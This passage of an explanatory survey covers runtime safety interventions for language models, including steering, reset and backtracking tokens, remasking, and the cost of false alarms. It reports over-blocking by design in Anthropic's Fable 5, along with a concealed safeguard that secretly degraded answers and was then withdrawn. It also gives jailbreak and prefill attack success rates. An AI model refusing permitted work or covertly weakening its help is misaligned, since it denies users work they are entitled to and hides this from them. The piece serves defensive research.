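Errors in the harm estimates also affect the two rules differently. They change the filter's output only for tokens near the threshold. If every estimate in the three-token example is within 0.05 of the truth, the filter keeps the same tokens, but an error of 0.1 could readmit "inserting" and restore its 20 percent probability. For reweighting, the paper proves that errors of up to η can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability. With λ at 2, that limit is 5 percent for errors of up to 0.05 and 10 percent for errors of up to 0.1. With λ at 10, the limits are 24 and 46 percent. The filter is therefore more robust than strong reweighting when few tokens are near the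 threshold, but it can be less robust than mild reweighting when many are.

### What filtering gained

To apply the filter, the system draws one token and scores it. If the token passes, the system keeps it and wastes little work, because the next step uses that token's hidden state anyway. If it fails, the system draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. The table shows results on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where 84 percent of the unsteered responses were harmless. The model that labelled the training responses also judged these responses.

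| Target share of safe responses disturbed | Harmless | Helpful | Left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 45 |

Some loss of helpfulness was unavoidable, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. In the first row, with a 5 percent target, the filter changed about 17 percent of all responses. If it kept to its target, these must have included most of the responses that would have been harmful, yet the share judged harmless didn't rise. A low threshold probably blocks the worst token but still lets the model produce much the same content with other tokens. The substantial gains in harmlessness came at targets of 25 percent and above, so the 2.8 percent in the worked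 example makes the filter look more effective than it is in practice.

In one of the paper's examples, a one-word change is enough to alter the rest of the answer. A user asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town, and both the unsteered and filtered answers warn that it is illegal to tamper with hydrants "without". The next word is "permission" in the unsteered answer, which goes on to give a step-by-step guide, and "authorization" in the filtered answer, which advises against it. Filtering can also make an answer more harmful. In another example, the unsteered model declined to explain Molotov cocktails, but the filtered one began to describe how to make them.

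On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76 to 93.5 percent, while exponential reweighting raised it only to 79.5 percent. That gap overstates the filter's advantage. The filter ran at the 85 percent target, which the researchers advise against, and changed about 88 percent of responses. Reweighting ran with λ at 0.2, the mildest strength they tried, which barely affects the three-token example. They chose these settings to test how both methods cope with noisy scores. Under the heaviest noise, the filter's share of harmless responses fell to between 85 and 87.5 percent. Reweighting's results hardly changed when they added noise, as one would expect if the score had little influence to begin with.

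On the other two datasets, where the filter had less extreme targets, the gaps were three and four points. When the researchers varied the strength of every method, the filter stayed closest to the original text, but its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was mostly similar to the others'. Its main advantage is that it leaves more responses unchanged.

### Steering by how toxic the text already is

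A system can also steer without predicting how the response will end. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, describe SASA, an earlier method that scores the text so far. They ran labelled toxic and non-toxic text through the generator and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each example. They then treated the two groups as clouds with the same shape but different centres, which gives a formula for the flat boundary between them:

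m = w · (h − b) / |w|

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

Here h is the current hidden state, μ₁ and μ₂ are the non-toxic and toxic centres, and Σ describes the clouds' shared spread. The margin m is the distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. For each candidate token, SASA computes the margin of the text with that token added. It rescales the candidates' margins to sum to 1, then uses them in place of V in exponential reweighting. Ko and colleagues prove, by the same reasoning as for V, that this gives the best trade-off between the rescaled margin and closeness to the original model.

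SASA produced less toxic text than Reward-Augmented Decoding, which steers with an external reward model. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that tend to draw toxic text, SASA's toxicity score was 0.426, compared with 0.481 for Reward-Augmented Decoding, at similar fluency. On AttaQ, another prompt set, the scores were 0.142 and 0.264, and SASA's text was more fluent. For toxicity, then, the generator's own hidden states were at least as useful as a second model.

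Toxic language is an easier case for this kind of method, because a single insult can make a sentence toxic and the margin can react immediately. The word "inserting" in a passage about Victorian locks provides much less evidence of harm, because the text so far still looks like history.

### Editing the hidden state

Choosing between candidates takes a lot of compute because the system may have to score many tokens for each one it writes. Instead, the system can edit the hidden state from which the model computes all the probabilities. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) provide some causal evidence that this can work in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* They replaced a model's late-layer activations on a harmful prompt with those from a nearly identical harmless one, and the next-token probabilities moved towards the harmless case.

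TRACE, the system built by Garg and colleagues, makes such edits only at some tokens. It learns 800 recurring patterns in the hidden states and matches each new token to the nearest one. To score a pattern, it looks at how many of the training responses containing it were harmful. Suppose 20 percent of all training responses are harmful, and a pattern appears in 90 responses, 60 of them harmful. To steady the estimate for rare patterns, the system adds ten imaginary responses with the overall rate of harm, which gives (60 + 2)/(90 + 10), or 62 percent. It then rescales the result so that the overall rate becomes 0 and certain harm becomes 1:

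s = (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.53

Any pattern with a score above zero counts as harmful. When a token matches one, the system rotates the token's hidden state, without changing its length, in the direction from that pattern's average to the average of the nearest harmless pattern. Higher-scoring patterns get larger rotations. For example, if a pattern's score is three quarters of the highest score and the overall strength is 0.5, the hidden state turns 37.5 percent of the way, which is 30 degrees if the full rotation is 80 degrees.

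TRACE also computes a running risk for the whole response, but it edits each token based on that token's own pattern, without waiting for the running risk to reach a threshold. This makes the steering selective, but edits are still common. With Qwen3-8B on prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the system edited about 63 percent of the tokens in harmful responses and 11 percent of those in safe ones. It edited 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses at least once. This is probably partly because a pattern counts as harmful if it is even slightly more common in harmful responses than average.

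However, refusals hardly increased. The table shows attack success rates on prompts that originally led to harmful responses, and refusal rates before and after steering on prompts that originally led to safe ones.

| Method | Attack success, Qwen3-8B | Refusals, Qwen3-8B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.3% | 24.8% | 85.4% | 30.7% |
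| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 25.0 → 32.6% | 59.2% | 30.9 → 35.6% |
| Refusal direction added at every token | 0% | 24.9 → 96.5% | 0% | 31.0 → 92.7% |
| Refusal direction added for suspicious prompts | 27.8% | 24.9 → 49.0% | 70.9% | 30.5 → 42.7% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 24.8 → 25.4% | 59.2% | 30.7 → 31.3% |

A plain reminder in the prompt stopped about as many attacks as TRACE did without any training, but it made the models refuse more often. TRACE did better on a second dataset, S-Eval, where it cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 63.4 to 6.2 percent and left refusals almost unchanged.

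Steering can damage safe answers without changing the refusal rate. Garg and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which doesn't detect garbled text. In their validation tests on Qwen3-8B with WildGuard prompts, 11 of 200 safe responses passed a basic check of text quality before steering and failed it afterwards. The steered versions of harmful responses were also very repetitive, averaging 0.51 for Qwen and 0.39 for Llama on a scale where 1 means that no three-word sequence occurs twice. The researchers acknowledge that some of the fall in attack success may come from worse text rather than safer content.

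Stronger edits stop more attacks but also damage more safe responses. When the researchers gave every harmful pattern the full rotation, attack success on Qwen3-8B in validation fell from 41 to 17 percent, but damaged safe responses rose from 10 to 30 out of 200.

TRACE adds only about 3 percent to generation time, but its record of edits is hard to use because most of the patterns involved have no clear meaning. When the researchers had another language model repeatedly name the patterns from examples, it gave consistent names to both the original pattern and its replacement in just 7.9 percent of edits.

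### Steering with an external score

The harm score doesn't have to come from the model generating the text. ARGS uses a separate reward model, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses OpenAI's Moderation API, an online classifier that returns only scores for a piece of text. The latter method changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model, and then has the model write the response again, so it affects token probabilities only indirectly.

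The model first writes a response, and the API scores it in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the system makes several copies of the embeddings, typically eight, with a little random noise in each. The model answers from every copy, and the API scores the answers. The system then estimates which direction makes the response more harmful:

g = average over copies of [ (score with noise − original score) / μ ] × noise

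Here μ is the size of the noise. Suppose the original response scores 0.6, one noisy copy scores 0.7 and another scores 0.2. The system moves the embeddings away from the first copy's noise and towards the second copy's noise, with the second move weighted four times as strongly. It repeats the process until the score is below 0.1 or it has taken ten steps. The changes are so small that each embedding still lies closest to its original word.

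The table shows how many responses the API flagged across 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and the average time spent on a prompt that needed steering.

| Model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Seconds per steered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 21.1 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the system keeps searching until its output passes the API's check, and the same API is then used to count unsafe outputs. Still, the experiment shows that an external score can guide what a model writes, even without any information about how the classifier computed it. The failures on Gemma suggest that the method depends on the model's own safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias think that a model with limited safety training may have no safe response close enough for the search to find.

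The researchers also tested the models on 210 harmless requests that look suspicious, and the harm scores didn't rise for any model. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't push models towards refusing. But a polite refusal also gets a low harm score, so the test can't show whether the answers were still useful.

The method needs access to the embeddings, so a company can't use it on models it can reach only through an online interface. It also works on whole responses, so the user has to wait while the model writes and rewrites. In the experiments, each response was only 128 tokens long. At thirty tokens a sentence, the burglary answer would have been cut off in its fifth sentence, and the API would never have received the sentence about the lock.

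## Can a model take back text it has already written?

Once the model has finished the sentence about the lock, steering the next token can't remove it. A system can still fix the answer by deleting the sentence, much as RAIN discards bad candidates during its search. Several methods train the model to trigger the deletion itself.

### Starting again with a reset token

The reset token designed by Zhang and colleagues removes everything before it from the version the user receives. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it can influence the second attempt.

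The training has two stages. In the first, each example consists of a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. The researchers cut y⁻ off at random points until Llama Guard 2, an external classifier, judged the fragment unsafe. They then trained the model to minimise

L = −log p( reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻ ) − log p( y⁺ | x )

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then answer safely, and the second teaches it to give the safe answer directly. The unsafe opening appears only as a condition, so the training never rewards the model for writing it.

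The second stage is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Two kinds of pair teach the model when to reset and when not to:

- An unsafe opening, a reset and then y⁺ is better than y⁻.
- y⁺ on its own is better than a safe opening, a reset and then y⁻.

The table shows the share of unsafe responses to 1,033 harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The comparison models were trained on the same data, but without the resets.

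| Model and training | Unsafe without resets | Unsafe with resets | Responses containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, first stage only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, first stage only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The first stage achieves little by itself because the models hardly ever reset after it. The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting unsafe rate as 6.1 percent, but the results table lists 5.2 percent for Llama and 6.1 percent for Gemma after reset training. Starting from 5.2 percent, Llama's unsafe rate fell by a factor of about three and a half, slightly less than the fourfold improvement in the abstract. Llama Guard 2 was used both to filter the training data and to score the trained models, so the models were trained and evaluated by the same standard.

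In those tests, the model always chose the most likely token. When it sampled tokens instead, as chat products usually do, Llama's unsafe rate rose to 14.4 percent without resets but only to 2.8 percent with them. Sampling sometimes produces a bad opening by chance, and a reset lets the model recover from it. Resets also worked when an attacker wrote the first words of the response, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that." This attack succeeded 85.0 percent of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6 percent against the one with resets.

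### Resets after a safe opening

Llama reset in half of its responses to the harmful prompts, but the comparison model answered only about 5 percent of those prompts unsafely. If both models began their responses similarly, roughly nine in ten resets interrupted a response that would have been safe. The true share may be lower, because a model that can discard an unsafe opening may be more likely to produce one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model refuses to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and refuses again in different words.

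The preference pairs may partly explain this. In the second kind of pair, the response with the needless reset also ends in unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid unsafe endings without learning to avoid needless resets. The researchers considered adding pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer but didn't try it.

On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12 percent. An operator can lessen both effects without retraining by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148. A reset probability of 90 percent then drops to about 6 percent, while one of 99.9 percent drops only to about 87 percent, so the adjustment mostly removes the less certain resets. In the experiments, subtracting 5 recovered most of the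 lost speed and left safety about the same.

Subtracting 20 doubled the unsafe rate, to roughly 3 percent. That is still below the comparison model's 5.2 percent, so some of the improvement probably came from the training rather than the resets, unless the models still reset occasionally despite the penalty. On ordinary prompts the models almost never reset, and the effect on speed was negligible.

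### Deleting only the bad sentence

A needless reset after three words wastes very little, but a justified one can waste a lot of good text when it comes late. If the model resets at the end of the sixth sentence of the burglary answer, it discards 180 tokens to remove 30. The five good sentences took five seconds to write, and the new response may not include them. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then one offensive comment.

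The method trains the model to emit a backtrack token, repeat the harmful passage word for word, emit a replace token, and write a safe version. The repetition identifies exactly which words to remove. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so an operator can adjust the logits for one policy without changing the others. A medical researcher, for instance, could turn off corrections of medical advice.

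For training data, a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters wrote 128,000 questions and answers that contained harmful sentences, each with a correction. Some of the harm was so slight that a full reset would be disproportionate. In an answer about what makes a good leader, for example, the correction changed "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident."

Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B continue 100 responses that began helpfully but had already turned harmful. Gemini 2.0 judged 52 percent of the continuations harmful when the model had ordinary instruction training, 45 percent when it was trained with an earlier reset method, and 9 percent when it was trained with BSAFE. The reset model probably did worse than BSAFE because it seldom reset so far into a response, since a reset removes the whole response, including any harm. BSAFE's training data, which placed harm anywhere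 in an answer, may therefore have mattered more than the length of the deletion.

Scores on mathematics problems barely changed, but a later test showed that the training data had made the model's ordinary answers worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, by several of the same researchers, reports that a judge preferred the answers of a model trained on this kind of data to a standard model's in only 28.2 percent of comparisons.

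The later method changes both the command and the data. The model names the type of violation and states how many tokens to delete, instead of repeating the harmful passage. For the burglary answer, it would delete 30 tokens and continue from the end of the fifth sentence. The new format saved about 73 tokens per correction compared with the older one, or roughly three seconds on a hosted model. But the model has to give the right number. If it deleted only 25 tokens, the first few words about the lock would remain.

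To create training examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into the model's own good answers, so they knew exactly where each violation started and how the answer should continue after it. The judge preferred answers from the model trained on this data 49.4 percent of the time, which is almost even.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a language model acting as a critic scored complete responses:

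| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response and deleted nothing | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in place | −1 |

These rewards imply a threshold for deleting. Let q be the probability that a passage is harmful, and suppose that every correction succeeds and the rest of the response is safe. The average reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for leaving it, so deleting is better when q is above about 43 percent. If every correction failed, the threshold would be about 65 percent. Unlike the reset method's preference pairs, this scheme penalises a needless deletion even when the response stays safe.

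The next table gives attack success rates across five Gemma and Llama models. The harmful requests come from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the second row, an attacker also placed harmful text in the middle of the response.

| Test | Ordinary instruction training | Deletion training, supervised | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 24–28% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
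| Harmful text placed mid-response | 68–81% | 3–6% | 3–7% |

Supervised training was enough for harmful text that someone else had inserted, as in its training examples. Reinforcement learning helped on plain requests, where the model had to correct text it had written itself. Even with a critic that was right on only 82 percent of 100 test cases, attacks using plain requests succeeded only 2 to 4 percent of the time.

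The researchers also blocked the deletion commands in one finished model. Attack success on the plain requests rose from 1 to 18 percent when they blocked every deletion, but only to 7 percent when they blocked just the deletions in the middle of a response. So most of the benefit came from deletions elsewhere, presumably near the start, where a full reset would discard little text. Partial deletion matters more for an answer like the student's, where the harmful text comes late and the rest is worth keeping.

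General ability hardly changed. Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 70.6 to 70.7 percent. This suggests the model seldom deletes correct answers, but it is only indirect evidence of how the model treats harmless text that resembles harmful text.

### How far back to go

A system can also choose the deletion point without training the model to count tokens. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) has the generator assess its partial response at checkpoints. If the generator judges the text harmful, the system returns to the last checkpoint that passed and samples again. With a checkpoint after every sentence, the system would delete only the sentence about the lock, provided the verdict was right.

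Deleting a harmful passage and sampling again may not be enough. Hu and colleagues used an external classifier to trigger a rollback of the newest tokens. Deleting and resampling left 10.1 percent of responses harmful, compared with 12.3 percent for the unmodified model in their pilot study. The rate fell to 4.5 percent when the generator filled the gap with a criticism of its own mistake. A fresh sample starts from the same text that led to the harmful passage, so it is often harmful too. Reset training keeps the discarded text in the context, and Zhang and colleagues found that their models almost always wrote safe text after a reset. The two experiments used different models and training, but both suggest that the second attempt improves when something in the context marks the first one as a mistake.

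The length of the rollback also matters. Hu and colleagues compared deleting more tokens with retrying a short passage more times. Extra retries stopped reducing the rate of harmful responses at about 4.5 percent. Longer deletions reduced it to about 1 percent with a similar delay, although response quality declined. One explanation is that a response often starts to go wrong well before the classifier flags it. If the fifth sentence of the burglary answer ended with "and the method still works today:", rewriting only the sixth would leave that lead-in to the method in place.

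### Erasing positions in a diffusion model

A diffusion language model can in principle erase the sixth sentence and fill the gap while keeping the text on both sides, if it has an added step that masks chosen positions again.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* chooses the positions from hidden states. The researchers average the hidden states of harmful responses and of safe ones, and take the difference:

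v = h̄(harmful) − h̄(safe)

After steering the early passes away from v, the system writes a full response and measures how far each token's hidden state h points along v. It masks every position where

h · v / |v| > θ

and the model fills those positions again. The process repeats until no position exceeds the threshold θ or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The safe examples were paraphrases of twenty refusals, so v may partly distinguish refusing from complying. If it does, the method could erase much of the burglary answer, not just the part about the lock.

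Results varied widely. Average attack success over three attacks fell from 34.2 to 0.6 percent for the Dream model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but only from 35.7 to 25.7 percent for LLaDA on another set, JailbreakBench. Dream's accuracy also fell, from 30.2 to 9.8 percent on a mathematics test and from 33.2 to 23.1 percent on MMLU, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve. Steering and remasking ran together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of erasing tokens.

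A revised version of the method checks for harm once, after the model has filled the first block. If the check fails, the system masks that block and 80 percent of the prompt, because an unmasked jailbreak prompt would keep steering the response towards harm. Mathematics scores on the same test stayed nearly unchanged. Timing also affected attack success, which in one experiment was 59 percent when the check came a quarter of the way through the response and 76 percent when it came at the end.

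*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the original approach, found a similar drawback. It adapted the approach to the base version of LLaDA and used openings that tend to draw toxic text. Unsafe continuations fell from 38.6 to 22.4 percent. But perplexity, which measures how improbable another language model finds the text, rose from 21 to 225, a sign that many continuations were barely coherent. The number of model runs also nearly doubled, from 32 to 62. Sampling eight continuations and keeping the best reduced unsafe continuations further, to 19.0 percent, with normal perplexity, but it needed 256 runs.

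Some newer diffusion models, called uniform-state models, have no masks and can change any token at any step, but the system still needs a way to choose which tokens to change. When Yusuf and colleagues applied the adapted method to two such models, reading the same layer in each, 35.1 percent of one model's continuations were unsafe and 63.5 percent of the other's were. The second model's rate without any safeguard was 68.5 percent, so the method lowered it by only 5 percentage points.

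### What the user sees

If the student's screen shows each token as soon as the model generates it, the student can read the sentence about the lock before it disappears. In the older BSAFE format, the model writes the harmful passage twice, so the interface has to hide both copies.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* proposes a small buffer that holds back the newest tokens until the model has had a chance to delete them. The buffer has to be as long as the longest passage the model might retract. With a 40-token buffer, the user would already have seen the first 60 tokens of a retracted 100-token passage. A longer buffer delays the start of every answer, including harmless ones. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, users waited for an average of 57 tokens in total, or about two seconds at 30 tokens a second. A full reset can delete everything back to the first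 word, so only holding back the entire response guarantees that the user never sees discarded text.

The reinforcement learning rewards don't account for this problem. A model gets the same +1 for writing a harmful sentence and then deleting it as for never writing it, even though the user may see the sentence before it is deleted.

Some products stop a response without retracting any of it. According to the developer page *Streaming refusals*, when Anthropic's safeguards interrupt a streamed answer, it ends with a "refusal" label and no message for the user. The developer has to explain the interruption in their application and can choose whether to remove the partial text from the screen. They must also remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal before the conversation continues, or the model will keep refusing.

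## What does a false alarm cost, and can it be undone?

A safeguard treats a wrongly flagged answer exactly as it treats a rightly flagged one. As the earlier example of a probe showed, most flags can be wrong when harm is rare, and this holds even for a much more precise detector. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so

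share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9.1 percent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

Acting on such flags can still make sense. Blocking every flagged exchange would prevent 95 harmful answers and spoil 1,000 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than about 10.5 times as much damage as a spoiled one. Help with a nerve agent easily passes that threshold, though a rude joke probably doesn't. The threshold is lower if the system can recover from its mistakes. If a wrong flag did a fifth as much damage, the threshold would fall to about two, just as it would if the detector raised a fifth as many false alarms.

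The average rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. They cluster by subject, so a virologist may see them often while a historian never sees one. If the errors were random, a rate of 0.1 percent per exchange would give someone who sends 200 messages in a session an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong flag.

### What the user loses

Suppose the burglary answer has six sentences, all harmless and none about the lock. The detector wrongly flags the third, which is about servants' doors. How much the student loses depends on what the system does next.

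| Response to the wrong flag | What the student loses | Does the student know? |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole answer | All six sentences | Yes, though perhaps not why |
| Hand over to a weaker model | Some quality, now and perhaps in later answers | Only if the interface shows a notice |
| Restart the answer | The three seconds spent on the first attempt, and any detail the second one omits | Only if the first attempt was on screen |
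| Rewrite the flagged passage | The point about servants' doors | Only if the original was on screen |
| Change a few token choices | Anything from nothing to the meaning of a sentence | No |

The responses to a false alarm that usually do the least damage are also the hardest to notice. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, try another model or complain to the company, which can then correct its classifier. If the system silently edits the answer instead, the student has no reason to do any of these. The calibrated filter described earlier limits how often steering disturbs safe answers, but not how badly it damages each one.

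Which kind of false alarm does more harm can change when software, rather than a person, uses the answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) points out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline ends the whole run. That is expensive, but the researcher finds out. If steering changed one number in the same step, the pipeline would carry on and produce a wrong result.

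### Handing the request to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When one of these classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice of the switch. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

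Anthropic also reported that more than 95 percent of early Fable sessions had no fallback. The remaining sessions include both correct and mistaken flags, so their share isn't a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.1 percent in the example, because a session can contain one message or hundreds.

A coding benchmark gives some idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that a model completes from a command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. Fable fell back in 20.9 percent of its trials, and Opus finished those. If the whole difference between Mythos and Fable came from these trials, Fable scored about 18 points lower on them than Mythos would have.

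That is much more than the 5.3 points between Mythos and Opus overall. Changing models halfway through a task may itself lower the score, or the classifiers may have been triggered by the tasks where Mythos had its biggest lead. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each model had only 445 trials. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, Fable scored 80.0 percent and Mythos 80.3, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the subject.

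The developer's settings determine what happens to the unfinished text when a classifier stops a response midway. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer with no fallback model should discard it. If there is a fallback model but no streaming, the system drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. With streaming, the text already on screen stays and the fallback model continues from it, so the student in the burglary example would get an answer that Fable began and Opus finished.

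Continuing is probably the better option after a false alarm, because the student keeps the good opening. It's riskier after a true alarm, because the harmful opening stays on screen and the second model has to continue from text that may make a harmful ending more likely. The second model also receives only the first one's text, without its reasoning or its unfinished work with software tools, which could be one reason why switching models in the middle of a coding task is disruptive.

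A single false alarm can affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original message may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the cause may be something the user never typed. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can edit the request.

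Not every flagged request goes to a second model. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up a fallback themselves, and Opus has safeguards that may also block the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their hidden reasoning outright.

Users also pay for some false alarms. When a classifier stops a response midway, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already written. In an earlier version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic promised not to charge for refusals that came before any text. By September 2026 it was charging for such refusals in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose these categories because its false positive rates were lowest there, but a user wrongly flagged in one of them now pays for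 an empty response.

### False alarms by design

Complaints about false alarms predate Fable. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The safeguards reportedly blocked prompts in Russian and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. These reports can't establish a rate, since nobody knows how many users had the same problem but didn't report it. They do show that people can identify errors when a block is visible.

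Many of Fable 5's false alarms were intentional. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. The margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that gets a request just past the boundary usually unlocks only a harmless request within the margin. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

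Later in June, Anthropic added a new classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. The classifier blocked their technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The gain in safety was probably small, because Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8, the model that takes over flagged requests, could find the same vulnerabilities.

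Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in detail. It generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. If the new classifier missed nothing that the old one had correctly flagged, at most about 15 percent of the old flags were on requests the company still wanted to block. That is close to the 9 percent in the worked example, although the main cause here was a deliberately broad rule rather than a detector's random errors.

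An operator can also relax its safeguards for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes such a scheme for security professionals. A request to test an exploit is less likely to be malicious if it comes from a verified security team, so a flag on it is even more likely to be a false alarm. Anthropic aims to decide the simplest applications within two days, which helps someone who does this work every week but not someone with one urgent question. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

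The fallback system was still in use in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, but users got no notice when this one took effect. Anthropic soon removed the description from its system card, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original text in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable answered these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but the safeguard reduced the quality of its help through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The system could alter the prompt before the model read it, push the model's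 hidden states in a chosen direction, or add a small set of specially trained weights.

The revised system card describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", so it made some answers less useful on purpose, for example on training infrastructure or chip design. The card also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but it doesn't attribute these to the version Anthropic launched. Neither description specifies which of the three methods Anthropic used at launch or how much worse the answers became.

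This safeguard was meant to make the answer less useful without the user finding out, whereas the steering methods described earlier try to remove harm while keeping the answer useful.

Anthropic defended the secrecy as a way to reduce false alarms. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker can learn from each refusal what is blocked and reword the request until one version gets through. Blocking a wider range of requests makes this harder. If attackers don't get this feedback, the operator can target a narrower set of requests, and Anthropic expected "very few false positives" as a result. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer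 than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Critics objected to the concealment more than to the restriction. In Fortune's (2026) summary, users expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Others feared the policy would obstruct academic research. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals, even visible ones.

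Anthropic may well be right about the number of false alarms, but its argument doesn't consider how much harm each one does. A researcher who gets a refusal can turn to another model within a minute, while one who gets a subtly worse design for a training system may spend days building it. The researcher also can't report the error, so nobody outside Anthropic could check how many false positives there were. The 0.03 percent figure, which would be 300 answers in the example of a million exchanges, doesn't show this either, because it covers all affected traffic, whether or not the safeguard was right to intervene.

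Secrecy also harms users whose answers the safeguard never changes. Once users know that a model may deliberately give weak answers on a subject, those who work on related subjects have reason to suspect that an ordinary mistake is deliberate.

The policy lasted about two days. By June 11 Anthropic had apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. Developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

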